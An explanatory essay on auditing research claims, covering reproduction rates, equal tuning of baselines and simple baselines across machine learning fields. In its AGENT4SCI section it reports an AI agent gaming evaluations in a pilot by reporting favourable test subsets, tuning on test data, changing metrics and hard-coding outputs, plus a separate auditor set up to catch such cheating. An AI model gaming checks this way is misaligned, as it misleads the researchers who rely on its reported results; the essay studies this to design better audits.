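*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, by Abid, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 public logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, a low bar given that the average paper had 16 claims. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers.

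Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers, or 11% of the total, and the rate must be higher among papers that more than one team attempted. In each conflict, at least one side was presumably wrong or had tested something slightly different, so a single attempt would have given a misleading answer for some of these papers. Some of the claimed falsifications also failed human review. A second attempt by a different model is therefore worth running when the first one fails.

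Participants in the challenge found a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between the theory and the code, and a score distorted by padding, the filler added to make texts equally long. Authors confirmed several of the findings and began corrections.

### Failed reruns and refuted claims

How much should a failed rerun count against a claim? Suppose that the claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and that the auditor never reproduces a false one. If it reproduces 41% of true claims, then after a failure the probability that the claim is true is

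(0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.37

So the failure lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 37%. If the auditor reproduces only 15% of true claims, the probability falls to 46%, and if it reproduces 95%, to about 5%. The percentages from RECLAIM are only stand-ins here, because nobody knows how many of its 100 claims are true. But they show that a failure can be strong or very weak evidence against a claim, depending on how often the auditor reproduces true claims.

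This also applies to papers written by humans. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that SAI, a company whose reviewing system reruns experiments, reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only 8 of 105 ICML papers. This does not show that the other 97 papers are wrong.

A failure to reproduce a result is more informative if the auditor shows that its set-up works on something else. If the auditor recovers the baseline's reported score in the same environment, with the same data and evaluation code, a broken installation no longer explains why the new method falls short. The auditor should call a claim refuted, rather than just not reproduced, only if it has found a specific error that others can check, such as the mismatched loss function in the ICML challenge, or has failed repeatedly in a set-up that demonstrably works.

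### Why agents' claims should be easier to rerun

Most of the classifiable failures in RECLAIM came from reconstructing someone else's work. Unchecked rebuilds, wrong experiments, wrong files and failed installations made up about 170 of the 299. An auditor could avoid most of these if it had the agent's container, with the exact code, data and command that produced the number. Human researchers seldom keep all of that. Iversen and colleagues found that incomplete code and mismatches between code and description were the most common discrepancies in the NeurIPS papers they audited.

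An agent can save everything with almost no effort, but it is still unknown whether this makes reruns much more reliable. Salunkhe and colleagues list it as an open question whether the results of automated research systems hold up under independent verification. The closest evidence is the FABSCORE auditor's high success rate on papers from FARS, but the auditor settled some of those claims by reading logs instead of running anything. Lee and colleagues found that agents often keep poor records even when told to keep good ones. A simple, direct test would give one auditor the saved environment and another only the report and the code, then have both try to reproduce the same agent-produced claims.

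In the invented example, the agent saved its environment. The auditor first repeats the run with the original seed to check that everything works, then changes the seed and retrains with the new loss. The second run scores 73.3%, 0.2 points below the claim and well within the tolerance of 0.8. The gain over the reported baseline of 71.0% would be 2.3 points, but that baseline is still untuned.

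## Rerunning baselines with equal tuning

The baseline's 71.0% in the invented example still comes from default settings, so the auditor now has to tune those settings and rerun the baseline. When Musgrave and colleagues did this for metric learning, most of the reported progress disappeared.

### What extra tries are worth

Suppose that a new method is just the baseline under another name. The settings matter, and a randomly chosen setting gives a score that varies around the average with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher runs the baseline with one random setting, tries 20 settings for the new method, and reports the best. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of n settings beats a single one on average by

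lead(n) = σ × n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where σ is the standard deviation, φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the share of values below x. For 20 settings and a σ of 1 point, the lead is 1.87 points, although the method adds nothing.

| Settings tried for the new method | Settings tried for the baseline | Average lead of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.16 points |
| 20 | 1 | 1.87 points |
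| 20 | 5 | 0.70 points |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 294 | 2 | 2.3 points |

The last row uses the numbers from the SMOTE study that compared 294 configurations with 2.

A lucky random seed can produce a similar lead, but that lead goes away when someone retrains the model. The 1.87 points come from a better setting, so they would persist with new seeds and on held-out data, and they would pass a significance test. The only way to show that the gain comes from unequal tuning is to tune the baseline too. In practice the bias is probably somewhat smaller, because someone usually chose the default settings deliberately, though often for a different model or dataset.

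### The procedure

1. List the methods. The claim record names the new method and its baseline. The auditor adds any standard rival that the agent passed over, as metric-learning papers passed over CosFace.
2. Fix everything that belongs to neither method, such as the data splits, the network, the length of training and the metric.
3. Write down which settings to tune for each method, and the range of values for each setting.
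4. Give every method the same tuning budget, for example 20 settings drawn at random from its ranges. Count the agent's reported setting as one of the new method's 20, and the default as one of the baseline's.
5. Score each setting on validation data and keep the best one for each method.
6. Retrain each method at its best setting with new seeds, and score those runs once on held-out data.

The retraining in step 6 is necessary because the best validation score is partly luck. When Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retrained their best models with new seeds in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), the original validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns.

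Random search is a well-established way to do step 4. *LSTM* (2015) compared a standard network for sequences with eight variants, and used random search to tune each variant separately on each of three datasets. Some automated tuners use earlier results to decide what to try next, but *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) tried one and got results comparable to random search.

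Random search also lets the auditor see what would have happened with a smaller budget, without any further training. If it sorts the n validation scores from worst (s₁) to best (sₙ), the expected best of k settings is

E(k) = Σ sᵢ × C(i−1, k−1) / C(n, k), summed from i = k to n

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose the new method leads by 2 points at k = 2 and by nothing at k = 20. Then it is easier to tune than the baseline, which is useful to know, but it isn't better once both are tuned. Lucic and colleagues likewise found that which method wins can depend on the budget.

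### Budgets, ranges and retuning

Equal tuning can mean an equal number of trials or equal compute. If the new method takes three times as long to train, running 20 trials of each method gives the new one three times the compute, while equal compute would give the baseline 60 trials to the new method's 20. The choice should depend on the claim record. Equal trials suit a claim that a method reaches higher accuracy, and equal compute suits a claim that it saves time or money.

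A method with many settings is harder to tune in 20 trials than a method with two. Lucic and colleagues accepted this disadvantage as fair because anyone who uses the method will face it. Melis and colleagues instead ran their tuner until it stopped finding improvements, which could take thousands of trials. This reduces the disadvantage for complicated methods but usually requires too much compute.

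The ranges searched for each setting can decide the result before any training starts. Weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small, works best at about 0.1 for one popular training algorithm and at about 0.6 for another. Searching from 0.01 to 0.2 for both would look neutral but badly handicap the second. The auditor should set the ranges itself before the first run and include the values that each method's inventors recommend. The agent can propose ranges for its own method but shouldn't choose them for the baseline. If the best value found is at the edge of a range, the auditor should widen that range, whichever method benefits.

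Retuning both methods is cleaner than tuning only the baseline. The agent has presumably tuned its own method already, but if it tried only one or two settings, tuning only the baseline can bias the comparison in the baseline's favor. The new method can lose little from retuning, because the agent's setting is among the 20 trials. An auditor short of compute could instead leave the new method alone and give the baseline as many trials as the agent gave its own method, a number the research record shows if it is complete.

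### Two early cases

Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM, a network design from 1997, with the recurrent highway network and NAS, two newer designs that had beaten it at predicting text. NAS came from an automated search over designs. They gave all three networks the same number of trainable parameters and used Google's automated tuner to choose the settings.

The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. On one standard text dataset, published models of roughly 24 to 28 million parameters had scored 69.0 for the LSTM, 65.4 for the highway network and 64.0 for NAS. With equal tuning at 24 million parameters, the LSTM scored 58.3, NAS 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. The LSTM, the oldest design, improved the most and scored best. Melis and colleagues suspect that the highway network gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly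 during development. They call this nearly unavoidable. On a third dataset, where models predict single characters, the LSTM and the highway network were about equal.

Lucic and colleagues compared seven kinds of GAN, an image generator in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They used the same architecture for all seven and tuned each one separately on four datasets. Nearly all could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and none consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper.

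### Faster training algorithms

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models, and researchers have proposed many replacements that they claim train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them against AdamW. Several of the papers proposing these replacements had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the replacements.

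Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately. They started from settings close to those its inventors had used, varied one setting at a time while holding the rest fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the settings until no change met that threshold. This was practical only for small models, so for larger ones they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with size, and for the largest, with 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated. A full search for AdamW at that size improved the loss by at most 0.003 over the extrapolated settings. An auditor checking a large model could use the same shortcut.

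To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss L after training on an amount of data D:

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

They then calculated how much data AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens (word fragments) to reach the same loss the other optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on small models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved the average score on ordinary language tests (67.2 for AdamW and 67.0 for Muon in the longest runs). Soap's inventors were among the few who had tuned the baseline independently, and their claim of 1.4 was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

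The ranking of two optimizers can also flip late in training, as the learning rate falls. An auditor that stops its trials early to save compute may therefore pick the worse optimizer.

However, equal tuning did not produce an agreed ranking. Semenov and colleagues, who ran a similar comparison at the same time, found that an optimizer called Mars beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, the amount of data a model processes before each update. Semenov and colleagues did their most careful tuning with batches of up to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Both groups tried to be fair but held different settings fixed. An auditor's verdict on a narrow gain can also depend on such choices, so the auditor should report them next to the result.

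### Baselines for reasoning models

In 2025 many papers reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, made language models better at mathematics. The baseline in these papers is usually the same model before the extra training. It needs no further training, but it still has settings, such as the prompt, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

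*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested reasoning models on the same software and hardware, with generation settings tuned for each model. It averaged results over ten random seeds on the smallest tests, where one question changes the score by about 3 percentage points.

One popular starting point was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Three models trained from it, called Open-RS, were reported to improve by 10 to 15% on several tests, but they scored between 28.9% and 31.3% in the rerun, and gains that small are well within the variation between seeds. Only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests. It scored 37.0% on the 2024 AIME and 30.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 28.7% and 22.3% for the starting model.

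Some gains survived. Reinforcement learning on a model with no earlier reasoning training raised its MATH-500 score from 64.3% to 79.4%, though the developer's own instruction-trained version scored 82.9%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, also held up well. These results make the protocol more believable, since a check that eliminated every gain would itself be suspect.

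The same year, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. Most reported a score for the untrained model far below the one in its official release or in standardised tests such as those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one should have. The likely causes included the wrong prompt format, poor extraction of answers, an unsuitable temperature and a short length limit.

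One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that even random rewards raised a model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. The model started at about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model, so about 15 of the 21 points might be available without training. A better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score, perhaps by just as much, which would leave the reported gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without rerunning the trained models, so their critique shows that the papers' evidence was weak, but not that the methods don't work. They ask researchers to release the weights in future. An auditor that has the agent's saved model can settle the question by running the model from before and after training under both evaluations.

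### A broken baseline

Tuning can't make up for bugs in a baseline's code. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) traced weak baselines in several papers to two bugs in widely used training software. Those papers claimed that their methods, which blend imitation of worked solutions with reinforcement learning, beat the standard practice of doing one after the other.

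When a batch of examples doesn't fit in memory, the software processes it in pieces and adds up the corrections to the model's weights. The first bug, the more serious one, threw away every piece except the first. The second counted groups of examples equally even when they contained different amounts of text. Neither caused a crash. The new methods ran in other software that didn't have the first bug, so that bug lowered only the baseline's scores.

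The imitation stage of the baseline averaged 48.3 points over six tests with both bugs, 54.0 after the researchers fixed them, and 53.8 in independent software. With the reinforcement stage added, the baseline scored 57.0 on a slightly different set of mathematics tests, while SRFT, the best of the new methods, scored 53.2.

SRFT's own imitation-only baseline was instead poorly tuned, with a learning rate ten times lower and a batch twice as large as in the other papers. These settings alone lowered its score by 5.5 points. With better settings, SRFT's lead over the baseline shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

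Limozin and colleagues did not give the new methods equal treatment either. They reran two of them, once each with the original settings, and used published scores for the others. SRFT also stayed ahead on tests outside mathematics, with 62.5 against 59.9. But the bugs are real, and the maintainers of one library have accepted the fix. An auditor should run an important baseline in a second, independent code base, or at least check that it reaches a score someone else has published. If the two scores differ by more than chance would explain, the auditor should find out why before tuning.

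### Agent gains that tuning does not explain

AGENT4SCI is good evidence that some of the gains agents report come from more than tuning. It has 25 tasks from 20 published benchmarks in 11 scientific fields, including carbon forecasting and RNA design. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the paper, code, data and best available model for each benchmark and told them to improve the score. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs for 12 hours, or 96 GPU-hours.

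In a pilot, the agent worked directly with the benchmarks' released files and gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks. It reported scores on a favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose settings, changed the metric or hard-coded the final outputs. Zhong and colleagues don't assume bad intent, since many of the files had no clear metric or fixed data split.

For the main experiment, Zhong and colleagues separated three roles. A worker agent improved the model but had access only to training and validation data. An evaluator scored the submitted model on the test data in a separate container, and an auditor checked the logs and code for cheating. The auditor flagged none of the runs. To test the auditing step, the researchers gave the five pilot cases to models from three companies, and each model caught all five. All three also rated 40 of the later runs clean. Five rather blatant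 cases are a small test, though, and the researchers say they can't rule out subtler misconduct.

They also reproduced every baseline before the agents started. On a benchmark for mapping terraced fields, the published score was 57.2, but the reproduction reached 69.9 because the released test set lacked images from five countries with difficult terrain. The best agent scored 73.7, which is 5% better than the reproduced baseline but would have looked 29% better than the published one.

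On each of the 20 benchmarks, at least one of the four agents beat the baseline. The average relative improvement was 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4% for Codex with GPT-5.4. Their makers have since replaced all four models. Of the 80 scores, 11 were below the baseline. Choosing the best of four agents by test score slightly favours lucky results, so the smallest winning gains, between 1% and 2%, may not be real, though luck can't explain the largest gain of 64%.

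Zhong and colleagues then tested how much tuning alone could achieve. On six benchmarks, they gave Claude Opus the same hardware and time but let it change only the settings already exposed in the baseline's configuration, not the loss, the architecture or any other part of the method. Search algorithms picked the values. The last column below comes from their survey of how the original papers had treated each baseline.

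| Benchmark | Improvement with full freedom (average of four runs) | Improvement with tuning only | Baseline already tuned by its authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | 0.5% | 0.2% | Yes |
| DART-Eval (genomics) | 6.1% | 2.7% | No |
| TIDMAD (physics) | 7.5% | 3.5% | No |
| CheMixHub (chemistry) | 11.6% | 1.4% | Yes |
| Mars-Bench (planetary images) | 45.9% | 4.3% | Yes |
| PFDelta (power grids) | 47.9% | 4.6% | Yes |

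Tuning recovered roughly a tenth of the gain on the last three benchmarks and a little under half on DART-Eval and TIDMAD. On ATAT the gain is too small to divide. So most of the improvement came from changes other than tuning. In one PFDelta run, the agent added the quantity the benchmark measures to the training loss and cut the error by 64%. On one Mars-Bench task, it replaced the object detector with a more suitable one and raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4.

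Tuning recovered the most on the two benchmarks whose baselines nobody had tuned before. Six benchmarks and one agent are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is what one would expect, because more tuning gains little when a baseline has already been tuned. The result is therefore little reassurance when an agent has compared its method with default settings, as in the invented claim.

A gain that isn't due to tuning can still be credited to the wrong thing. The new detector on Mars-Bench is a real improvement to that system. But if an agent had switched detectors and added a new loss together, then credited the loss, it would have repeated the margin-loss comparison of 2017, in which only the new method had the better network. Extra compute can mislead in the same way. On the carbon benchmark, Claude Opus improved the score by 14.7% by combining 14 models that took about 49 GPU-hours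 to train, while the baseline takes 4.5. Whether that comparison is fair depends on whether the claim is about the best achievable forecast or about a better method. To isolate the method's effect, the auditor can give the baseline the same detector, or the same number of models, and measure the remaining gain.

### The invented claim after tuning

In the invented example, the auditor keeps the agent's network and data, sets ranges for the learning rate, weight decay and the new loss's own settings, and tries 20 combinations for each method. It picks the best combination for each method on validation data, retrains both methods ten times with new seeds, and scores them once on held-out data. The tuned baseline averages 72.7% and the tuned method 73.4%.

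The gain is now 0.7 points. Of the original 2.5, better settings for the baseline account for 1.7, and the remaining 0.1 is the small drop in the new method's own score. If scores still vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about

0.7 ± 1.96 × 0.3 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.4 to 1.0 points

The new loss seems to help on this dataset. But the pass rule requires an average gain of at least 1.25 points, and even the top of the interval is below that.

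## Adding trivial and simple baselines

In the invented example, the new loss was still 0.7 points ahead of the standard one after equal tuning. But both losses train the same neural network, so comparing them can't show whether the task needs a neural network, or how much of the 73.4% score almost any model could reach. The auditor therefore adds two simpler baselines. The first always predicts the same class. The second is boosted trees, a standard model that combines many small decision trees and trains quickly on an ordinary processor.

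| Competitor in the invented example | Accuracy | What the comparison can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial predictor (always the same class) | 50.0% | A metric on which a useless model scores well |
| Simple baseline (boosted trees) | 72.1% | A method more complicated than the task requires |
| Tuned rival (same network, standard loss) | 72.7% | A gain that comes from unequal tuning |
| New loss, tuned | 73.4% | |

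The boosted trees score 1.1 points higher than the agent's untuned baseline. Running them takes very little work, and an auditor that did so first would have had good reason to suspect that the 71.0% was too low.

### Recommendation systems

Comparing a new method with a tuned rival is not enough if the whole family of methods is weak. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined neural networks that recommend items such as films or articles. They collected 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and could reproduce 7 of them with the released code and data. They kept each network at its published settings and compared it with much older methods, using the evaluation procedure from the network's original paper. The trivial baseline recommended the most popular items to everyone. Most of the simple baselines were nearest-neighbour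 methods, which recommend items similar to those a user already liked, or items that similar users liked. They tuned each simple method with 35 automated trials.

Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. On the Epinions dataset, recommending the most popular items put the right item among the first five suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 42% for one network. The network's inventors had not tried that rule. The nearest-neighbour methods reached at most 38%, so an auditor that added simple baselines but no trivial one would have counted this as a win for the network.

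Another network, SpectralCF, lost even to the most-popular rule on two datasets but won by a large margin on a third. This looked odd, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that the popularity of items in the released test data was very different from what random sampling would give. When they split the data again as the SpectralCF paper described, SpectralCF retrieved 18.4% of the relevant items in its top 20, compared with 18.5% for the most-popular rule and 29.1% for the best simple baseline.

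The exception was Mult-VAE, which beat all the simple methods by 10 to 20%. Its lead over a carefully tuned linear model from 2011 was at most 5%, and the lead disappeared on one measure of ranking quality. The same linear model also beat NeuMF, a network later papers had used as a strong baseline, on a standard set of film ratings. If researchers compare each new network only with earlier networks, one weak baseline can make years of papers look like progress. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a longer follow-up, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

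### Forecasting

Transformers, the network design behind language models, became popular for long-range forecasting around 2020. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared five of them with linear models on nine datasets, including electricity use, road traffic and weather. The simplest of the linear models computes each future value as a weighted sum of past values:

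X̂ = WX

where X is the recent history of one series, X̂ is the forecast and W is a table of weights that the model learns. In most cases, the linear models' error was 20 to 50% lower than that of the best Transformer. The trivial predictor, which repeats the last observed value, did very badly on electricity and traffic. On exchange rates, however, its error was about 45% lower than the best Transformer's.

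Earlier papers had missed this because their non-Transformer baselines forecast one step at a time and fed each forecast into the next, so errors accumulated. The Transformers predicted the whole period at once. Zeng and colleagues suspected that this difference explained most of the reported advantage, so they built a simple model that also predicted the whole period at once. Similarly, when an auditor checks a new method that combines a complicated part with a plain one, the most informative simple baseline keeps only the plain part.

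Within months, Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) replied with *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, which introduced PatchTST, a Transformer that reads a series in short blocks instead of single points and, like the linear models, processes each series separately. Zeng and colleagues had given their linear models 336 past steps and the Transformers only 96, but this doesn't seem to have held back the best of the older Transformers on the traffic data, where its error was 0.597 with 336 steps and 0.587 with 96. PatchTST did benefit from the longer history. With 336 steps, its error on traffic was 0.367, against 0.410 for the linear model, and it was generally ahead on other datasets, especially large ones. The comparison with linear models had shown that five particular Transformers were poor forecasters, not that Transformers in general are unsuited to forecasting.

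### Gene perturbation, and a dispute about the metric

Biologists can switch genes on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Because they can't test every combination, researchers have trained large models on data from millions of cells to predict the results. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five of these foundation models and two other deep-learning models.

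The main dataset covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs that biologists had made more active. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits. They compared the models with a rule that predicts no change, and with an additive rule that sums the effects of the two genes:

prediction for A and B together = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

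Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive rule. The additive rule can't find gene pairs whose joint effect is surprising, but no model beat the rule that predicts no change on that task. For single genes absent from the training data, none of the deep models consistently beat a linear model or the average of the training results. The researchers asked the models' inventors to check their code. One group sent a fix that made its model worse, so the published figures use the original code. The study covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

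The main objection concerns the metric. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, argue that common metrics give high scores to a model that always predicts the average. One popular metric correlates the predicted and actual changes relative to untreated control cells. The actual change for one perturbation has two parts:

change from control = (this perturbation − average of all perturbations) + (average of all perturbations − control)

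The second bracket is the same for every perturbation. If it is large, always predicting the average correlates well with the response to every perturbation, even though the prediction doesn't depend on which gene was perturbed. Ordinary squared error has a different weakness, which is that most genes hardly respond, so a model can miss the few that do and still have a low average error.

Mejia and colleagues instead measure changes from the average of all perturbed cells and give more weight to genes that respond distinctively. They also add a positive control, which splits the cells that received the same perturbation into two halves and uses one to predict the other. This is like repeating the experiment, and no model should be expected to do much better. But on one dataset, the repeat scored worse on ordinary squared error than always predicting the average, because half the cells give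 a noisier estimate. With the new weights, the repeat scored better than the average.

They then retrained GEARS, one of the criticised models, with the weighted error as its loss. On gene pairs, its median score rose from −0.07 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect and the average prediction gets zero or less. On unseen genes the improvement was smaller, and GEARS beat the average prediction only on the 5% of perturbations that had the most responding genes. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* extends the argument to 14 datasets and 13 metrics, and reports that deep models beat the average, control and linear baselines on metrics that separate positive from negative controls, and sometimes beat the additive rule too. If the average prediction is a negative control, as it is for Mejia and colleagues, beating it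 on such a metric is weak evidence, and beating the linear model is better evidence.

Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, agree with critics that comparing with control cells flatters the average prediction, but they find the alternative harder to interpret and note that it has no obvious baseline. Scoring only the genes that respond most has the drawback of removing all the negative examples. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, ran a broader comparison of 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. Additive and linear baselines still often beat more complex models on gene pairs when at least one of the two genes had appeared alone in training. But a deep model called PerturbNet was clearly best at identifying which genes respond, and rankings changed with the metric. The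 simple baselines were therefore a fair challenge, but the conclusion that deep learning does not help was too broad.

An auditor should test a metric before using it to rank anything. A trivial predictor should score near the bottom and a repeated measurement, where one exists, near the top. If they score about the same, a win on that metric means little. The auditor must also compute the trivial score on the exact data in the claim record. Sun, Zhu and Chen found in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines* that a simple majority vote was right 62 to 80% of the time on curated gene benchmarks but did far worse on the full, unfiltered data.

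### An AI that builds the baselines

In all three fields, people who knew the subject chose and built the simple baselines. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to do this, so it is the closest existing test of this step.

Ellington and colleagues took 36 prediction tasks from papers that presented deep-learning methods, published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. The tasks included predicting how well a substance dissolves, how strongly a drug binds to a protein and how much force a finger exerts, based on recordings from electrodes in the muscle. AI agents screened the papers, listed the possible tasks in each and rebuilt the data, and people checked that the choices were appropriate. The agents had instructions to prefer the task closest to the paper's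 central claim over an easier one. The researchers stopped at the first complete set with at least three tasks in each of eight scientific fields and at least three from each *Nature*-family journal. They didn't use baseline results to choose tasks.

Claude Opus 5 built the baselines in a sealed container with no internet access except the connection to the model, and the test answers were kept outside. It could write one script and run it once, for up to 30 minutes on four CPU cores, with no GPU or pretrained models. The prompt asked for "a reasonable baseline model", so only these limits kept the result simple. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a neural network library. Some of the "simple" baselines were therefore small neural networks. When one of these matches a claimed result, it shows that a model needing little compute is enough,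 but not that the task can be done without a neural network.

Ellington and colleagues measured the result by simple baseline strength, the share of a method's gain over a trivial predictor that the simple baseline recovers:

strength = (simple baseline − trivial predictor) / (new method − trivial predictor)

A value of 0 means that the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means that it matches the method. Subtracting the trivial score matters because a trivial predictor can score high. On a task about how chemicals change gene activity, the published method's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, while a trivial predictor reached 0.86. Without the subtraction, the trivial predictor would seem to achieve 89% of the method's performance.

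The builder tried every task five times, and the authors took the median strength for each task. Across the 36 tasks, these strengths had a median of 0.955 and a mean of 0.857. On 12 tasks, the typical simple baseline matched or beat the published method.

Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no score, 22 of them because of ordinary bugs such as arrays of the wrong shape. Counting all 23 as zeros lowers the mean to 0.796 but leaves the median unchanged. Six tasks had a strength below 0.5. All six had raw sequences or molecular structures as inputs instead of tables, and each had at least one crashed attempt. Several other tasks with such inputs had strengths close to 1, so the input type alone doesn't explain the low values. An auditor has no reason to copy the one-run rule and should let the builder fix its bugs. It should also make several attempts and keep the one with the best validation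 score, which gave a mean strength of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for the median attempt.

More compute helped a little, if at all. On nine tasks, four of which were also among the 36, a single attempt averaged 0.88 with either 30 or 150 minutes. The best of five attempts averaged 0.90, ten rounds of revision 0.92, and five hours of revision 0.96. None of these gains was statistically significant. In the longer runs, but not the 30-minute ones, the builder could also read the published score in the task documentation, and in two of the five-hour runs it used published scores to estimate its own test result. The 30-minute version looks good enough for a first check.

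Ellington and colleagues then withheld information on nine tasks to find out what the builder needed.

| What the builder received | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Full paper, all training data | 0.88 |
| Abstract, all training data | 0.83 |
| No paper text, all training data | 0.82 |
| Abstract, half of the training data | 0.80 |
| Abstract, a tenth of the training data | 0.62 |
| Abstract and test inputs, no training data | 0.17 |
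| Abstract only | 0.00 |

Only the last two rows differ significantly from the first. The builder clearly needs the data but can do without most of the paper, which suits an auditor that should not rely on the agent's own account. However, a low value can mean that the builder misunderstood the task. The documentation for the finger-force task specified a separate model for each person and direction of movement. The median strength was 1.01 with that instruction and 0.15 without it. The auditor should therefore look for such a cause before concluding that the new method is much better.

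The figure of 0.955 also has weaknesses. Ellington and colleagues compared the baselines with published scores and did not rerun the deep-learning methods, so differences between the rebuilt and original data could have favoured either the baselines or the deep-learning methods. For 13 tasks, they compared a result from one data split with a published score that was sometimes an average over several splits. The documentation included the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. They checked the scripts and found no sign that the builder had used these scores, but access to them could still have influenced its work. Some of the papers or datasets may also have been in Claude's training data. The study covers only one model and only supervised prediction, in which a model learns from examples with known answers.

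It also tested papers by human scientists, and nobody has yet published the same test on agent-produced claims. An audit would be more reliable in one respect, because by this stage the auditor has rerun the new method and can compare its score with the baseline's on the same data.

### What a strength of 0.94 means

For the invented claim, the calculation is

strength = (72.1 − 50.0) / (73.4 − 50.0) = 22.1 / 23.4 ≈ 0.94

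So boosted trees achieve 94% of the new method's improvement over always giving the same answer. This does not refute the agent's claim that its loss trains a network better than the standard loss does, because boosted trees use neither loss. It would be strong evidence against a different claim, such as that the dataset requires a neural network. It also helps anyone deciding whether 1.3 more points of accuracy are worth training one.

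An improvement can be real and useful even when this value is high, because the trivial predictor usually does far worse than both models. In the forecasting results for traffic data, repeating the last value gives an error of 2.723, compared with 0.410 for the linear model and 0.367 for PatchTST. The linear model's strength against PatchTST is therefore 2.313/2.356, or 0.98. PatchTST's error is still 10% lower, a reduction that engineers who manage traffic might well want.

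The strength also depends on the trivial predictor. If 70% of the examples in the invented dataset belonged to one class, always choosing that class would score 70.0%. The same two accuracies, still 1.3 points apart, would then give a strength of 2.1/3.4, or 0.62. If the new method does worse than the trivial predictor, as the Transformers did on exchange rates, the denominator is negative and the strength is meaningless. The auditor should therefore always report the three raw scores next to the strength, and should choose the trivial predictor before the first run.

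### When the claim is about an optimizer or a training recipe

Many claims by agents fall outside Ellington and colleagues' test. An agent that edits a training script may report a better optimizer or a recipe that gives a language model a lower loss in five minutes. Boosted trees can't replace a language model, so the auditor needs a different kind of simple baseline.

The best substitute is probably the smallest change to the standard recipe that might produce the same gain. The unchanged recipe takes the place of the trivial predictor, and the auditor can calculate the same kind of ratio:

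share recovered = (loss with old recipe − loss with small change) / (loss with old recipe − loss with new recipe)

For a new optimizer, the obvious simple baseline is the old optimizer with a better learning rate, as with AdamW in Wen and colleagues' tests. If the new recipe uses more compute, the auditor can train longer with the old one. If the agent made several changes at once, the auditor can keep only the simplest, as Zeng and colleagues did when they kept direct forecasting and dropped the Transformer. If the claim is that the agent's search found something clever, the auditor can compare it with a random search over the original script's settings, using the same number of trials.

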